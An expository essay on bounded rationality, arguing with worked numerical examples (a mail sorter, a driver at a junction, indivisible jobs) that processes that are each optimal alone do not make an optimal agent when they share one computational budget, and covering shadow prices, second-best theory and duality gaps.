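# Why separately optimal processes do not make an optimal agent when they share one computational budget

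## Rationality for agents with limited computation

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents, whether people, animals, robots or computer programs, reason and choose well with limited time, memory and energy. For example, a driver approaching a junction may have about a second to notice a cyclist, recall which way to turn, and plan the turn. These are different tasks, but they must share that second and the driver's attention.

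That second is the driver's *computational budget*, the limited amount of a resource that all of an agent's mental work must share. A *process* is any function inside the agent that uses some of the budget, such as perception, memory search or planning. People have tight limits. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* recounts, the psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that short-term memory holds about seven items, later work suggests it may hold as few as four, and people can visually track only four or five moving objects. Machines have larger budgets, but theirs are limited too.

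### What expected utility leaves out

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, an agent gives each possible outcome of an action a utility, which is a number for how good that outcome would be. The agent multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. The rational action is the one with the highest total.

Expected utility theory leaves out the work of calculating expected utility. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, described this problem in the 1960s, in a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. He imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from mathematics the person already accepts, and the theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so the only rational bet is on the correct digit. To comply with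 the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for this cost, and suspected, but could not prove, that the attempt would lead to paradox.

Checking one's beliefs for consistency, another modest-looking demand, is far worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak: with only 140 logically independent beliefs there are about 1.4 × 10^42 cases to check, which would keep a very fast supercomputer busy for 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia describes the cases as pairs of beliefs, which must be a slip, since 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The figure fits the number of ways of marking each belief true or false.)

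None of this shows that expected utility is wrong about which action is best. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, points out that a chess player with a winning strategy has good reason to play it, however hard it is to find. But the theory runs into trouble as a standard for deliberation, because an agent that assumes thinking uses no resources never has a reason to stop. Much more general theories have the same gap. *AIXI*, an idealised agent that weighs up every environment a computer could simulate, picks the policy with the highest expected reward, but *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that the ideal version ignores the agent's own computation.

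### Simon's move

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon (1955) set out to replace the "global rationality" of economic man with behaviour that real organisms have the information and computing capacity to carry out. In any problem of choice, the chooser controls some things and must take others as given. Simon suggested that part of what is given, "the environment", may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". An animal's top speed limits what it can do, and so does the speed at which it can think. The driver must therefore take the slowness of recall as given, just as they must the presence of the cyclist at the junction.

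Simon's own examples were mostly of shortcuts. He estimated that sixteen moves (eight a side) from a middle-game chess position can unfold in about 10^24 legal ways. A player who looks only for a line leading to a clearly won position can get by examining fewer than 100 of them. Simon thought the approximations organisms use may well be worse than the best their limited capacities allow, but his account offers little guidance on what the best use of those capacities would be.

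### Four standards

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes four properties that one might want an intelligent system to have.

A *perfectly rational* agent acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has. Choosing an action takes computation, which takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments.

A *calculatively rational* agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate. Many programs have this property, but it can be of little use. A chess program that searches every line to the end will find the right move, but may take 10^50 times too long.

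An agent with *metalevel rationality* finds the best combination of computations and action for each decision, counting the time the computations take. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1971 as "type II" rationality, which maximises expected utility after accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. In chess, each computation looks one move further along some line of play, and a metalevel-rational player runs the series of computations that yields the best move before time is up. But finding that series also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem.

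An agent has *bounded optimality* if its program does as well as any program its hardware can run. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, applied the term to a system that picks the available inference method with the greatest expected value after accounting for losses from delay. Russell and Subramanian widened the choice from inference methods to whole programs.

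Their definition is easiest to read next to the one for perfect rationality. Let E be a set of environments the agent may face, with a probability for each. An agent function f is a bare rule that says what the agent does at each moment, given everything it has perceived so far. Let V be the expected value of the history that results: how well the agent as a whole does, or *whole-agent value*. Then a perfectly rational agent has the function

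f_opt = argmax V(f, E), over all agent functions f,

where "argmax" means the item that gives the highest value. Now let M be a machine and L_M the set of programs that M can run. A bounded-optimal agent has the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M.

Both lines maximize the same quantity over different sets of candidates. Bounded optimality excludes most agent functions because no program on M can produce their actions at the right time. In tournament chess, for example, the function that always plays for the most expected points exists mathematically, but no program on an ordinary personal computer implements it. A program that searched each position to the end would run out of time before it finished. But only finitely many programs fit in the computer's memory, so at least one of them must have the best expected score. Unlike perfect rationality, bounded optimality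 is therefore always attainable in principle.

Russell and Subramanian judge programs rather than actions because designers control programs, which then generate the agent's computations and actions. A standard for single actions or single episodes of thought may be one that no program can meet. The best program can also include suboptimal steps, because it is judged by its average performance. Suppose a chess program uses a crude, fast rule in quiet positions. The rule sometimes picks a worse move than a few more seconds of computation would have found, but over a tournament it may save enough time for difficult positions to earn more points than it loses. Metalevel and bounded optimality coincide only when the designer builds the agent for a single decision in a single situation.

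A familiar objection is that this standard only moves the difficulty. If finding the best move is hard, finding the best program for finding moves must be harder, and an agent that tried to do so would need a further program for the search, and so on. Icard replies that the standard is for evaluating the agent from outside, so the agent need not compute it or aim at it. Sometimes the agent does best by this standard if it doesn't think at all. I think this answers the regress on most readings of it, but someone else still has to find the best program.

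A designer, a learning process or natural selection still has to find the program, which may be infeasible for complex agents. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge this and also define a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well as any other program does on the original machine. Psychologists use the stricter idea, bounded optimality, to explain human habits of thought, an approach called resource-rational analysis.

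### The mail-sorting machine

A designer can work out the best program for a simple agent exactly. Russell and Subramanian consider a machine that scans the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The designer has a stock of recognisers, each a neural network with a known run time and accuracy, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of recognisers to run in order, and the designer must choose the list. The machine runs the list until it ends or time runs out, then acts on the answer from the most accurate recogniser that has finished.

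The answer depends on how the machine pays for time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two recognisers: a quick one that takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one that takes 6 seconds and is right 90% of the time. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and anything else 0. The expected value per letter is then:

| How time counts | Quick only | Slow only | Quick, then slow |
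|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline at exactly 7 seconds | 0.60 | **0.90** | 0.60 |
| Each second costs 0.05 | 0.50 | **0.60** | 0.50 |
| Each second costs 0.10 | **0.40** | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Deadline at random between 0 and 10 seconds | 0.48 | 0.36 | **0.54** |

With a known deadline, the best the machine can do is run the most accurate recogniser that can finish in time. A fixed penalty per second can change which recogniser is best, but the best program still runs only one, because the machine uses only one answer and time spent computing another would be wasted.

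When the deadline is uncertain, the next letter may arrive at any moment, and a machine that runs only the slow recogniser may not have an answer by then. Running the quick one first provides an answer if the interruption comes between 2 and 8 seconds, which has probability 0.6, and so adds 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It also delays the slow recogniser's finish from 6 seconds to 8, which cuts the chance of a slow answer from 0.4 to 0.2 and loses 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, less than the gain. In general, the value of a list of recognisers is the sum, over its recognisers, of the accuracy of the best answer so far times the probability that the deadline falls after that recogniser finishes and before the next one does. There is always an optimal list in increasing order of accuracy, because a worse answer that arrives after a better one only uses up time.

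Running processes in sequence is not always better than running a single process when the deadline is uncertain. In Russell and Subramanian's small example, three processes have accuracies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and run times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline falls somewhere in the first 10 seconds. Running all three in order is worth 0.25, the same as running the middle one alone.

They then simulated the sorter with 40 networks, assuming that accuracy rises steeply with run time and then levels off. When letters came every ten seconds on average, the best sequence of networks beat the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. Its lead grew as arrival times became more variable. The 7% depends on the assumed accuracy curve, so a real sorter might gain more or less. The machine gets a signal when the next letter arrives, so it can always act on the answer it has by then. They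 do not cover the case without a signal.

Horvitz describes the same dependence in a medical setting. A system in an intensive-care unit has to estimate the probability that a patient has some condition before deciding on a costly treatment. One method improves its estimate slowly but ends up more precise, while another gives a rougher estimate sooner. The patient is already struggling to breathe, so delay is harmful from the start, but at first the slower method is still the better choice. If the patient suddenly shows critical signs of poor oxygenation, delay becomes much more harmful and the rougher method becomes the better choice, although neither method has changed.

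So even for one task, the best procedure depends on how much is lost by taking longer. In the mail sorter, the rate at which letters arrive determines that loss, and the recognisers have the machine to themselves. When the driver at the junction searches memory for the next turn, that takes time away from watching the cyclist, so the loss from giving time to one process depends on what the others could have done with it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats this as part of any agent's work, since the agent has to decide both what to do and how much computation, information and attention to spend on deciding. What happens when several such tasks share one machine, and each has a procedure that would be best if it ran alone?

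## What it would mean for the budget to decompose

Suppose an agent has T units of computational budget to divide among n processes. The *share* of a process is the part of the budget that it receives. Write x1 for the first process's share, x2 for the second's, and so on. The agent, or whoever designs it, must choose the shares to

maximise V(x1, x2, …, xn), subject to x1 + x2 + … + xn ≤ T, with no share below zero.

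Let V(x1, …, xn) be the value of the whole agent when it runs the best program that divides the budget into shares x1, …, xn. We take the best program because the shares alone don't determine which procedure each process runs, or in what order. Finding the best shares, and the best program for those shares, is therefore the same problem as finding the best program overall, which is how Russell and Subramanian define bounded optimality.

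A *decomposition* replaces this problem with n separate ones, one for each process. This is attractive because the separate problems are much smaller. If six processes can each run in ten ways, there are a million combinations to compare, but only sixty options if the designer can settle each process on its own. Psychologists who explain one mental process at a time rely on something similar. Haas and Klein (2020), in *Holistic resource-rational analysis*, object that the method they criticise cannot capture how processes compete for shared resources.

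Much depends on what "optimal" means for a single process. It could mean any of the following:

- *Optimal alone*: the process works in the way, and with the amount of budget, that would be best if no other process needed any.
- *Optimal within its share*: the process makes the best use of whatever share it has.
- *Optimal at a common price*: every process faces the same price per unit of budget, and each has the share at which its value minus its payment is highest.

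These are easy to confuse because under each, a process does its own job as well as it can in some sense, but they have very different consequences for the agent.

### Ten units for two processes

The driver's second at the junction can be divided into ten units of a tenth of a second. Process A watches the cyclist and process B recalls which way to turn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that x units spent on A yield a value of 12√x, that x units spent on B yield 6√x, and that whole-agent value is the sum of the two. Both processes have *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further unit adds less than the one before.

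| Units for A | Units for B | Value from A | Value from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 37.9 | 0 | 37.9 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 26.8 | 13.4 | 40.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 33.9 | 8.5 | **42.4** |

The driver can find the best split, 8 and 2, by starting with all ten units in A and moving them to B one at a time. With the first move, A loses about 1.9 and B gains 6. With the second, A loses about 2.1 and B gains 2.5. With the third, A would lose 2.2 and B would gain only 1.9, so the driver should stop at two. Allowing fractions of a unit does not change the answer. The *marginal return* on a process, the extra value from a little more budget, is 6/√x for A and 3/√x for B, and these are equal when A has four times as much budget as B.

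If A were the driver's only task, the driver would do best to give it all ten units, and the same is true of B. Doing both would take twenty units, but the driver has only ten, so A and B cannot both get the amount that would be best for each alone. If the driver gives all ten units to A, the total is 37.9, which is worse than an even split.

The two processes do not interfere with each other, their curves are smooth, and the driver knows both curves exactly. The recommendations still clash because there is not enough time for both. This happens whenever the budget *binds*, meaning that the best amounts for each process alone add up to more than T. If watching gained nothing after four units and recall gained nothing after three, the driver could give each process all it can use and have three units left over.

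Scarcity can change which procedure is best for a task, as well as how much time the task gets. With a deadline at 7 seconds, the mail-sorting machine did best to run its slow recogniser (6 seconds, 90% accurate) rather than its quick one (2 seconds, 60%). If two letters arrive together and share the same 7 seconds, the machine can run the slow recogniser on one letter and ignore the other, for an expected value of 0.90, or run the quick one on both, for 1.20. Running one of each would take 8 seconds, which is too long. The machine should therefore use the quick recogniser on both letters, even though the slow one would be better for either letter alone.

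### Making the best use of a share

In every row of the table, each process is optimal within its share, because each curve gives the most that a process can yield with a given number of units. For A, that maximum is 12√x with x units. The totals still range from 19.0 to 42.4, because optimality within each share does not determine what the shares should be. A designer could therefore make every component of an agent optimal in this sense and still divide the budget badly.

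It is usually necessary, though. Suppose the driver has found the best split but recalls the turn by a clumsy method, when a better one would take the same two units. Switching methods would raise the value from B without changing the value from A. The total would go up, so the driver was not doing as well as possible.

That argument assumes that B affects the agent only through B's own score. If whole-agent value depends on anything else about B, such as which mistakes it makes, the argument fails. Suppose that the driver takes a long look ahead followed by a quick second look, and brakes if either look reveals a cyclist. Of every 100 cyclists, the long look catches 80. The driver can use the second look in two ways, which take the same time:

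- Looking ahead again catches 70 cyclists, all of them among the 80 already seen.
- Looking in the mirror catches 40, including the 20 that the long look missed.

The second look catches 70 cyclists if it is at the road ahead and 40 if it is at the mirror, so looking ahead is optimal by the second look's own score. But the driver catches only 80 cyclists in total by looking ahead, and all 100 by checking the mirror. The best driver therefore uses a second look that is not optimal within its share of the budget.

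The designer could repair this by scoring the second look on the cyclists it adds, which are 0 and 20. This gives the right answer, but the new score depends on what the long look caught, so the designer can no longer decide on the second look separately. I think this is the main difficulty with proposals to save a decomposition by giving each process a better objective. An objective that fully accounts for the other processes may be as hard to work out as the original problem.

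### A common price

A common price per unit makes each process's own problem account for the competing uses of the budget. The driver should give either process another unit only when that unit adds more than the price. At the right price, which economists call the shadow price, this rule gives A eight units and B two. If the price is too low, the shares add up to more than ten units, and if it is too high, some of the budget goes unused.

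A process that is optimal on its own acts as if computation had a price of zero, so it takes everything it can use. This is harmless only if there is enough for every process. A process that is optimal at any given price is also optimal within the share it ends up with, since otherwise a better procedure could produce more value from the same share. Optimality at a common price is therefore a stronger requirement than good use of a given share, because it also provides a way to set the shares. But a common price does not work for every agent.

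### What stands in the way

The obstacles to separate optimisation are scarcity, indivisible or increasing returns, dependence between processes, order and timing, shared structure, and the computation needed to divide the budget. Scarcity, the mildest, stops processes from being optimal alone, but in the driver's case a common price still leads to the best split.

A price can fail to select the best plan when work is indivisible. Suppose the machine with two letters has 8 seconds instead of 7. Its best plan is now to run the slow recogniser on one letter and the quick one on the other, for an expected value of 1.50. But the letters are identical, so at every price except 0.075 per second, the same recogniser is best for both. At 0.075 the two recognisers are equally good, and some other rule has to decide which letter gets which.

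With increasing returns, equalizing marginal returns can even produce the worst split. Suppose two processes each yield x² from x units, so each unit adds more than the one before. Giving five units to each process yields 50 in total, while giving all ten to one yields 100. Marginal returns are equal at the even split, as they were at the driver's best split, but no other way of using all ten units yields less.

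When processes depend on each other, they may not have separate value curves. Suppose that whole-agent value is the product of two processes' shares of the budget, because what one produces is useless without the other. Splitting ten units evenly gives a value of 25, while giving all ten to one process gives 0. An extra unit for the first process adds value equal to the number of units the second has, so the value of that unit can't be calculated without knowing the second's share. Pipelines, in which one process works on another's output, often behave somewhat like this.

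Order and timing matter even when the shares and the procedures stay the same. Under the mail sorter's random deadline, running the quick recogniser before the slow one is worth 0.54 and the opposite order is worth 0.36, although the quick one uses 2 seconds and the slow one 6 in both cases.

Shared structure is a different kind of obstacle. Two tasks that use the same internal representations can disrupt each other when they run together, and extra time may not prevent this.

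Finally, working out a good division uses some of the budget. In the driver's case, the best split beats the even one by about 2.2. If finding it uses one of the ten units, the best split of the remaining nine (7.2 and 1.8) yields 40.2, exactly what an even split of all ten yields with no calculation. If finding it takes more than one unit, the driver should divide the time evenly instead.

### Conflicting goals

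Processes that compete for a budget can look like people with conflicting goals. The economist Theodore Groves gives the example of low-level employees in a large organisation, who may pursue objectives quite different from the organisation's, particularly when its leaders have too little information to monitor them. A department head who wants a bigger department might exaggerate what the department would do with more money. The organisation then has to find incentives for honesty and effort.

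The driver does not have this problem, because A and B contribute to the same total and neither would gain from misreporting its curve. The driver still has to work out that A should get eight units, and better incentives would not help with that because there is no conflict of interest to remove. In practice, however, the two problems can occur together, because a designer who rewards each component for its own score may end up with components that act much like a department that wants to grow.

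### Members of a team

Team theory removes the conflict of interest between agents. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) defines a team as a group of agents who act together to minimise a common cost but do not necessarily share all their information. A team's plan is *person-by-person optimal* if no member could lower that cost by changing only their own part of the plan.

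A plan can meet this standard and still be a poor one. Suppose two friends want to meet but cannot contact each other. Meeting at the station is worth 10 to them, meeting at the café is worth 6, and missing each other is worth nothing. If both are heading for the café, neither can do better by being the only one to switch to the station, although both would be better off if they met there.

The economist Roy Radner showed in 1962, as Gupta and colleagues recount, that this cannot happen in a class of teams where the only person-by-person optimal plan is also the best plan for the team. In these teams, what each member knows does not depend on what the others do, and the common cost is smooth and strictly convex, the counterpart of diminishing returns.

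Radner's result does not apply to the driver's problem, even though the driver's curves are smooth and have diminishing returns. At the even split, giving A more time without taking any from B breaks the budget, and giving A less lowers the total. The same is true of B. Changing one share alone cannot raise the total, and this holds for every split that uses all ten units, even the one that gives A nothing and yields 19.0. In Gupta and colleagues' model, each agent has its own set of possible actions, whereas under a shared budget the shares open to A depend on how much B already has. The driver can improve on the even split only by changing both shares at once.

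Differences in information can also make a problem hard to solve. The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen devised a small problem in which the second of two agents sees only a noisy version of what the first has done. He proved that it has a best solution, but according to Gupta and colleagues nobody knows its explicit form. A mind may face this difficulty too, since its processes may not all have the same information. But even if every process had full information, the driver would still have to divide ten units between two uses.

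### The theory of second best

The closest analogue to the budget problem comes from welfare economics. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1973, first published in 1956), Lipsey and Lancaster argued that economists in apparently separate fields had been rediscovering a single theorem. The theorem shows that when an economy cannot satisfy all the conditions for an ideal allocation of goods, it is often a mistake to satisfy as many of them as possible.

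The model behind it is quite general. As Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets it out, the task is to maximise a function F(x1, …, xn) subject to a constraint G(x1, …, xn) = 0. At the best point,

Fi / Fn = Gi / Gn, for every i,

where Fi is the marginal return on xi, and Gi measures how much of the constraint a little more of xi uses up. In economics the x's are quantities of goods and F is social welfare. Wiens argues that nothing in the mathematics depends on this reading, and suggests the performance of algorithms as one other place where the theorem might apply. For a computational budget, every unit uses up exactly one unit, so every Gi is 1, and the conditions simply require equal marginal returns on all processes. The driver's split of 8 and 2 meets them.

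A second-best problem arises when something further prevents one of these equalities, so that

F1 / Fn = k × G1 / Gn, for some k other than 1.

Lipsey and Lancaster showed that the other equalities are then in general no longer desirable, even though the agent could still achieve them.

For example, suppose a third process, C, plans the turn with a yield of 6√x, and the driver's budget rises to 12 units. The best shares for A, B and C are 8, 2 and 2, with a total yield of 50.9. Now suppose the driver can only alternate evenly between the cyclist and the turn, so A and B must get equal shares. The marginal return on A is then always twice that on B, which is the constraint above with k = 2. Giving each process 4 units would still equalize the marginal returns on B and C, for a total of 48.0. But giving A and B about 4.9 units each and C about 2.2 raises the total to 48.7. Any extra time for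 C has to come half from A and half from B, so C's marginal return should equal the average of theirs, which is one and a half times B's.

Wiens reports that the original conditions still hold only if F and G meet certain "separability" requirements, and he treats an additive value function as enough to escape the theorem. Additivity is not enough in this example. The driver's values are additive, but the marginal returns on B and C should still differ, because the constraint ties B's share to A's. Additivity does preserve the original condition between processes outside that constraint. If there were a fourth process D, also outside it, the driver should still equalise the marginal returns on C and D.

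Not every shortage is a second-best problem. In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of dividing a day between work and walks in the forest, which cannot total more than 24 hours. That limit, like the driver's ten units, is part of the original problem, and the conditions for the best split already take it into account. Some further constraints also leave the remaining conditions unchanged. If A's share were fixed at 5 of the 12 units, the driver should still divide the rest equally between B and C, at 3.5 units each. Wiens makes the same general point, that some constraints require only the adjustments one would expect.

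Schwarz also notes that the theorem concerns the rates at which one thing trades off against another, and does not imply that the best achievable amounts are far from the ideal ones. In the three-process case, C's share rises only from 2 units to about 2.2. If the driver left it at 2 and divided the rest evenly, the loss would be about 0.01, compared with 0.7 if the driver equalized marginal returns for B and C.

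Economists still disagree about what to do when even the second best is out of reach. Yew-Kwang Ng has argued that, under quite general conditions, it is then optimal to satisfy the first-best conditions one at a time. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, disputes this and reads the original theorem as showing that the effect of any one change on welfare depends on the context. The driver's case supports Lipsey on this point, because equalising B and C is right when A's share is fixed but wrong when A's share has to equal B's.

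## Putting a price on computation

The common price that divides the driver's time correctly comes from the method of Lagrange multipliers, which replaces a limit on a resource with a charge for using it.

### From a limit to a charge

Suppose that whole-agent value is a sum, v1(x1) + … + vn(xn), where vi(xi) is what process i yields from xi units, and that the shares can add up to at most T. Instead of enforcing the limit, let the agent pay a price λ for every unit it uses beyond T and receive λ for every unit it leaves unused. It then maximises the *Lagrangian*,

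L = v1(x1) + … + vn(xn) − λ(x1 + … + xn − T),

which is the same as

L = [v1(x1) − λx1] + … + [vn(xn) − λxn] + λT.

Each bracket contains only one process's share, and the last term contains no shares. For a given λ, the agent can therefore maximise L by maximising each bracket separately. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this step to divide computation among the questions put to a language model. The limit makes each question's share depend on the others, but once the unit price is fixed, each share can be chosen separately.

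Within a bracket, another unit is worth having as long as it adds more than λ. If the curve is smooth and has diminishing returns, the best share is where the marginal return has fallen to λ. Since λ is the same in every bracket, all the processes that receive anything end up with equal marginal returns, which is called the *equal-marginal-return rule*. Some processes may receive nothing. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026), which divides a budget of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) among several tasks, gives no tokens to a task whose average return per token would be below λ however many it received.

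In the driver's case, the marginal return on A (watching the cyclist) is 6/√x, so the best share for A at price λ is 36/λ². The best share for B (recalling the turn) is 9/λ². Economists call these amounts the processes' demands.

| Price per unit | Demand from A | Demand from B | Total demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| 2.12 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 2.50 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 7.2 |

At a price of 1, the two processes together would use 45 units, but the driver has only ten. Raising the price λ to √4.5, or about 2.12, reduces the total to exactly ten. The processes then get 8 and 2 units, which is the best split.

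No other split of ten units can do better. A and B have each maximised their own bracket, so no other split has a higher L at this price. When the driver uses exactly ten units, the charge is zero and L equals whole-agent value. When a split uses fewer, its L is its value plus the price of the unused units. In both cases the split's value is no higher than its L, so it cannot exceed 42.4.

### What the price depends on

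This method needs whole-agent value to be a sum, because otherwise L does not separate into brackets. A change of scale can sometimes produce a sum. *ZEBRA* (2026), a method for dividing a budget among the phases of a language-model pipeline, takes logarithms when value is a product, since the logarithm of a product is a sum and the same split maximises both. If value is the product of two processes' shares of ten units, a process with share x has a marginal return of 1/x on the logarithmic scale, and a price of 0.2 gives each process five units, which is the best split. But this doesn't work when value is, for example, the product of two shares plus a third share, because no change of scale turns that into a sum of three separate curves.

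If returns diminish and the resource is divisible, total demand for computation falls smoothly as the price rises, so some price makes demand equal to the budget. Otherwise, demand can jump from above the budget to below it, and no price makes the two equal.

Even when the right price exists, a small error in it can cause a large loss. At a price of 2.50, about 18% too high, the driver leaves 2.8 units unused and gets a total of 36.0, which is worse than an even split.

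The right price, λ, is also a *shadow price*, meaning the gain in whole-agent value per unit of a very small addition to the budget, when the agent already divides the budget well. The best total from T units is √(180T), which is 42.4 for ten units and 44.5 for eleven. The eleventh unit adds about 2.07, slightly less than the price of 2.12, because returns diminish as the unit is spent. An agent with several limited resources needs a price for each. *CLAUSE* (2025), a system that answers questions by searching a network of facts, has separate limits on links, steps and tokens. At its best policy, each limit's multiplier gives the accuracy gained per unit if that limit were relaxed.

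Because the price depends on all the uses of the budget, a process's best share can change even when its own task does not. Suppose a pedestrian approaches the kerb, and watching the pedestrian yields 12√x, the same as watching the cyclist. At the old price, the three processes' best shares would total 18 units, so the price has to rise to 2.85. A's best share then falls from 8 units to 4.4, although the cyclist is just as dangerous and A turns time into value as it did before. If the driver kept A at 8 units and divided the rest as well as possible between the other two, the total value would be 52.9, compared with 56.9 at the new price.

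### Cost as lost opportunity

Psychologists and philosophers often build a cost of thinking directly into their models. Icard distinguishes two ways of treating limited resources. On the *cost-theoretic* approach, the value of running a program π is

V(π) = U(π) − C(π),

where U(π) is how well the program does at its task and C(π) is the cost of its computation. On the *panoramic* approach, the theorist leaves out C, considers only programs that fit within a fixed budget, and compares them by U alone.

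In the panoramic approach to the driver, we list all the ways of dividing ten units between A and B and pick the one with the highest total. In the cost-theoretic approach, we can study A alone, subtract 2.12 for each unit, and find that 12√x − 2.12x is highest at 8 units. Both approaches give the same answer, but the second requires the number 2.12, which depends on B.

Icard argues that this kind of cost stands in for *opportunity cost*, the value a resource would have had in its best other use. On his view, mental resources, like banknotes or oil, are valuable only for what an agent can get in exchange for them. In his example, which is close to the driver's, searching memory for whether the next turn is right or left is worth the resources because arriving at the right place on time matters more than whatever else those resources could do.

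The cost of an option is the value of what the agent would have done with the same resources if that option had been unavailable. An option is therefore worth more than it costs exactly when it is better than the next-best use of the resources, that is, when it is the best option. Talking about cost then seems to add nothing. Icard accepts this whenever the theorist has a complete list of the possible uses, because comparing them already accounts for every opportunity cost.

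A redundant charge can also do harm. Suppose that A and B are the only uses for the driver's time, and a theorist who has listed every split also subtracts 3 per unit for mental effort. The best choice under the formula is now to use five units, for a yield of 30, and leave the other five idle. This may be right if effort really is that unpleasant. But if the charge was meant to represent the value of using the time elsewhere, it is a mistake, because the time has no other use.

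Separate costs are useful when no one can list all the uses of a resource. Cells use ATP, the molecule that supplies them with energy, to maintain the electrical state of neurons, build proteins and make neurotransmitters, and nearly every process takes time. Icard calls such resources "causally promiscuous", a term from the philosopher Colin Klein. Their units are also interchangeable, since one molecule of ATP is as good as another. The theorist can therefore count the units a program uses and prefer programs that use fewer, without tracing what each unit would have done elsewhere.

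Counting units gives the right cost only if cost is proportional to the amount used. Let C̃(π) be the measured amount, such as the number of steps. The assumption is that if one program uses twice as much as another, its true cost is also twice as high. The value of a program is then

V(π) = U(π) − C̃(π)/β,

with the same conversion factor β for every program. (Psychologists often fit β to people's behaviour.) In this formula 1/β has the role of the price λ. Icard presents proportionality as an idealisation. The value of a resource rises less than proportionally with its quantity, but theorists usually deal with quantities small enough for a straight line to be a fair approximation.

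The driver's quantities are not small in this sense, because A takes most of the budget. The true cost of A's share is what B loses by not having it. B loses about 4.3 when A takes four units and about 10.5 when A takes eight, so the loss more than doubles. At 2.12 per unit, the charge for eight units would be 17.0, far more than B loses. The price still gives A the right share because that share depends only on what the last bit of time would have been worth to B, which is 2.12 per unit.

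The error matters when the choice is all or nothing. Suppose watching the cyclist requires a single look that takes eight units and is worth 15. If the driver looks, B gets the remaining two units and yields 8.5, for a total of 23.5. If the driver doesn't look, B gets all ten units and yields 19.0. The driver should therefore look, but at 2.12 per unit the look appears to cost 17.0, more than it is worth. A proportional cost that correctly determines how much time to give a process can still give the wrong answer about whether to run it at all.

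The choice of unit also matters. Theorists have measured the cost of thinking in energy, computing steps, memory and, more abstractly, information. These measures will often rank programs differently, and the true cost can be proportional to two of them only if those two are proportional to each other.

### Where prices fail

Suppose an agent with 10 units of computation can choose among three jobs, each of which it must do completely or not at all. The first takes 6 units and is worth 10. The second and third each take 5 units and are worth 8. The best choice is to do the last two, which uses all 10 units and yields 16.

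No price leads to this choice. The first job is worth 1.67 per unit, and the others are worth 1.60. Any price low enough to make the second and third jobs worth doing also makes the first worth doing, and the three together take 16 units. Between 1.60 and 1.67, only the first job is worth doing, for a value of 10, and above 1.67 none is. At exactly 1.60, the agent is indifferent about the last two jobs but still wants the first, which leaves too little of the budget for either of the others. *HybridFlow* (2025) derives the same kind of rule for deciding which parts of a task to send from a small local language model to a larger one in the cloud. The rule sends the parts whose benefit per unit of cost is above λ. It can have the same problem when it is used to divide a fixed budget among indivisible jobs.

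Prices can still be used to calculate an upper bound on what the agent can achieve within its budget. For any λ, the highest possible value of L is such a bound, by the same argument that showed the driver's split to be the best. At a price of 1.60, the term λT is 16, the first job adds 10 − 9.6 = 0.4, and the other two add nothing, so no plan within the budget can yield more than 16.4. No other price gives a tighter bound. The difference between this *dual bound* and the true best of 16 is the *duality gap*. The gap is only 2.5% of the best value, yet the plan chosen at this price yields 10. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the agent can reach the best value by following prices.

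*Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) shows that multipliers do not require smooth curves and apply to any value function over any set of options. They may produce no solution, but any solution they do produce is correct, a property Everett called "fail-safe". If a plan maximises value minus the price times the amount of the resource used, then no plan that uses the same amount or less can be better. Diminishing returns and divisibility are therefore conditions for finding a suitable price, not for trusting the result.

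A letter in reply, *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”* (1965), argued that the method is not fail-safe in simple cases where the value function lacks diminishing returns. Each priced problem is easy to solve, but there may be no evident way to combine the answers into even a rough solution to the original problem.

For the two processes that each yield x² from x units, equalizing marginal returns leads to the split worth 50 instead of the one worth 100. Prices do a little better. If neither process can use more than ten units, each does best with all ten when the price per unit is below 10 and with none when it is above 10. At exactly 10, each does equally well with all ten or none. The best plan, in which one process takes all ten units and the other takes none, is consistent with that price, but so are the plans in which both take ten or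 neither takes any. The agent therefore needs a further rule, such as letting one process choose first.

The problem is worse with 15 units. The best plan gives one process 10 and the other 5, for a total of 125. But at every price each process still takes either 10 units or none, so together they use 0, 10 or 20. The largest of these that fits the budget is 10, which leaves 5 units idle and yields 100. As Everett claimed, this is the best plan for an agent with 10 units, but the agent has 15, so the letter's objection also holds.

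### Many small jobs

The failure with indivisible jobs matters less when there are many jobs. Suppose the agent has 100 units and ten copies of each of the three jobs. At a price of 1.60, it does all ten large jobs, which take 60 units, and is indifferent about the twenty smaller ones. Eight of those fill the remaining 40 units. The total value is 164, which equals the dual bound, so there is no gap. Repeating the best plan for ten units ten times would yield only 160.

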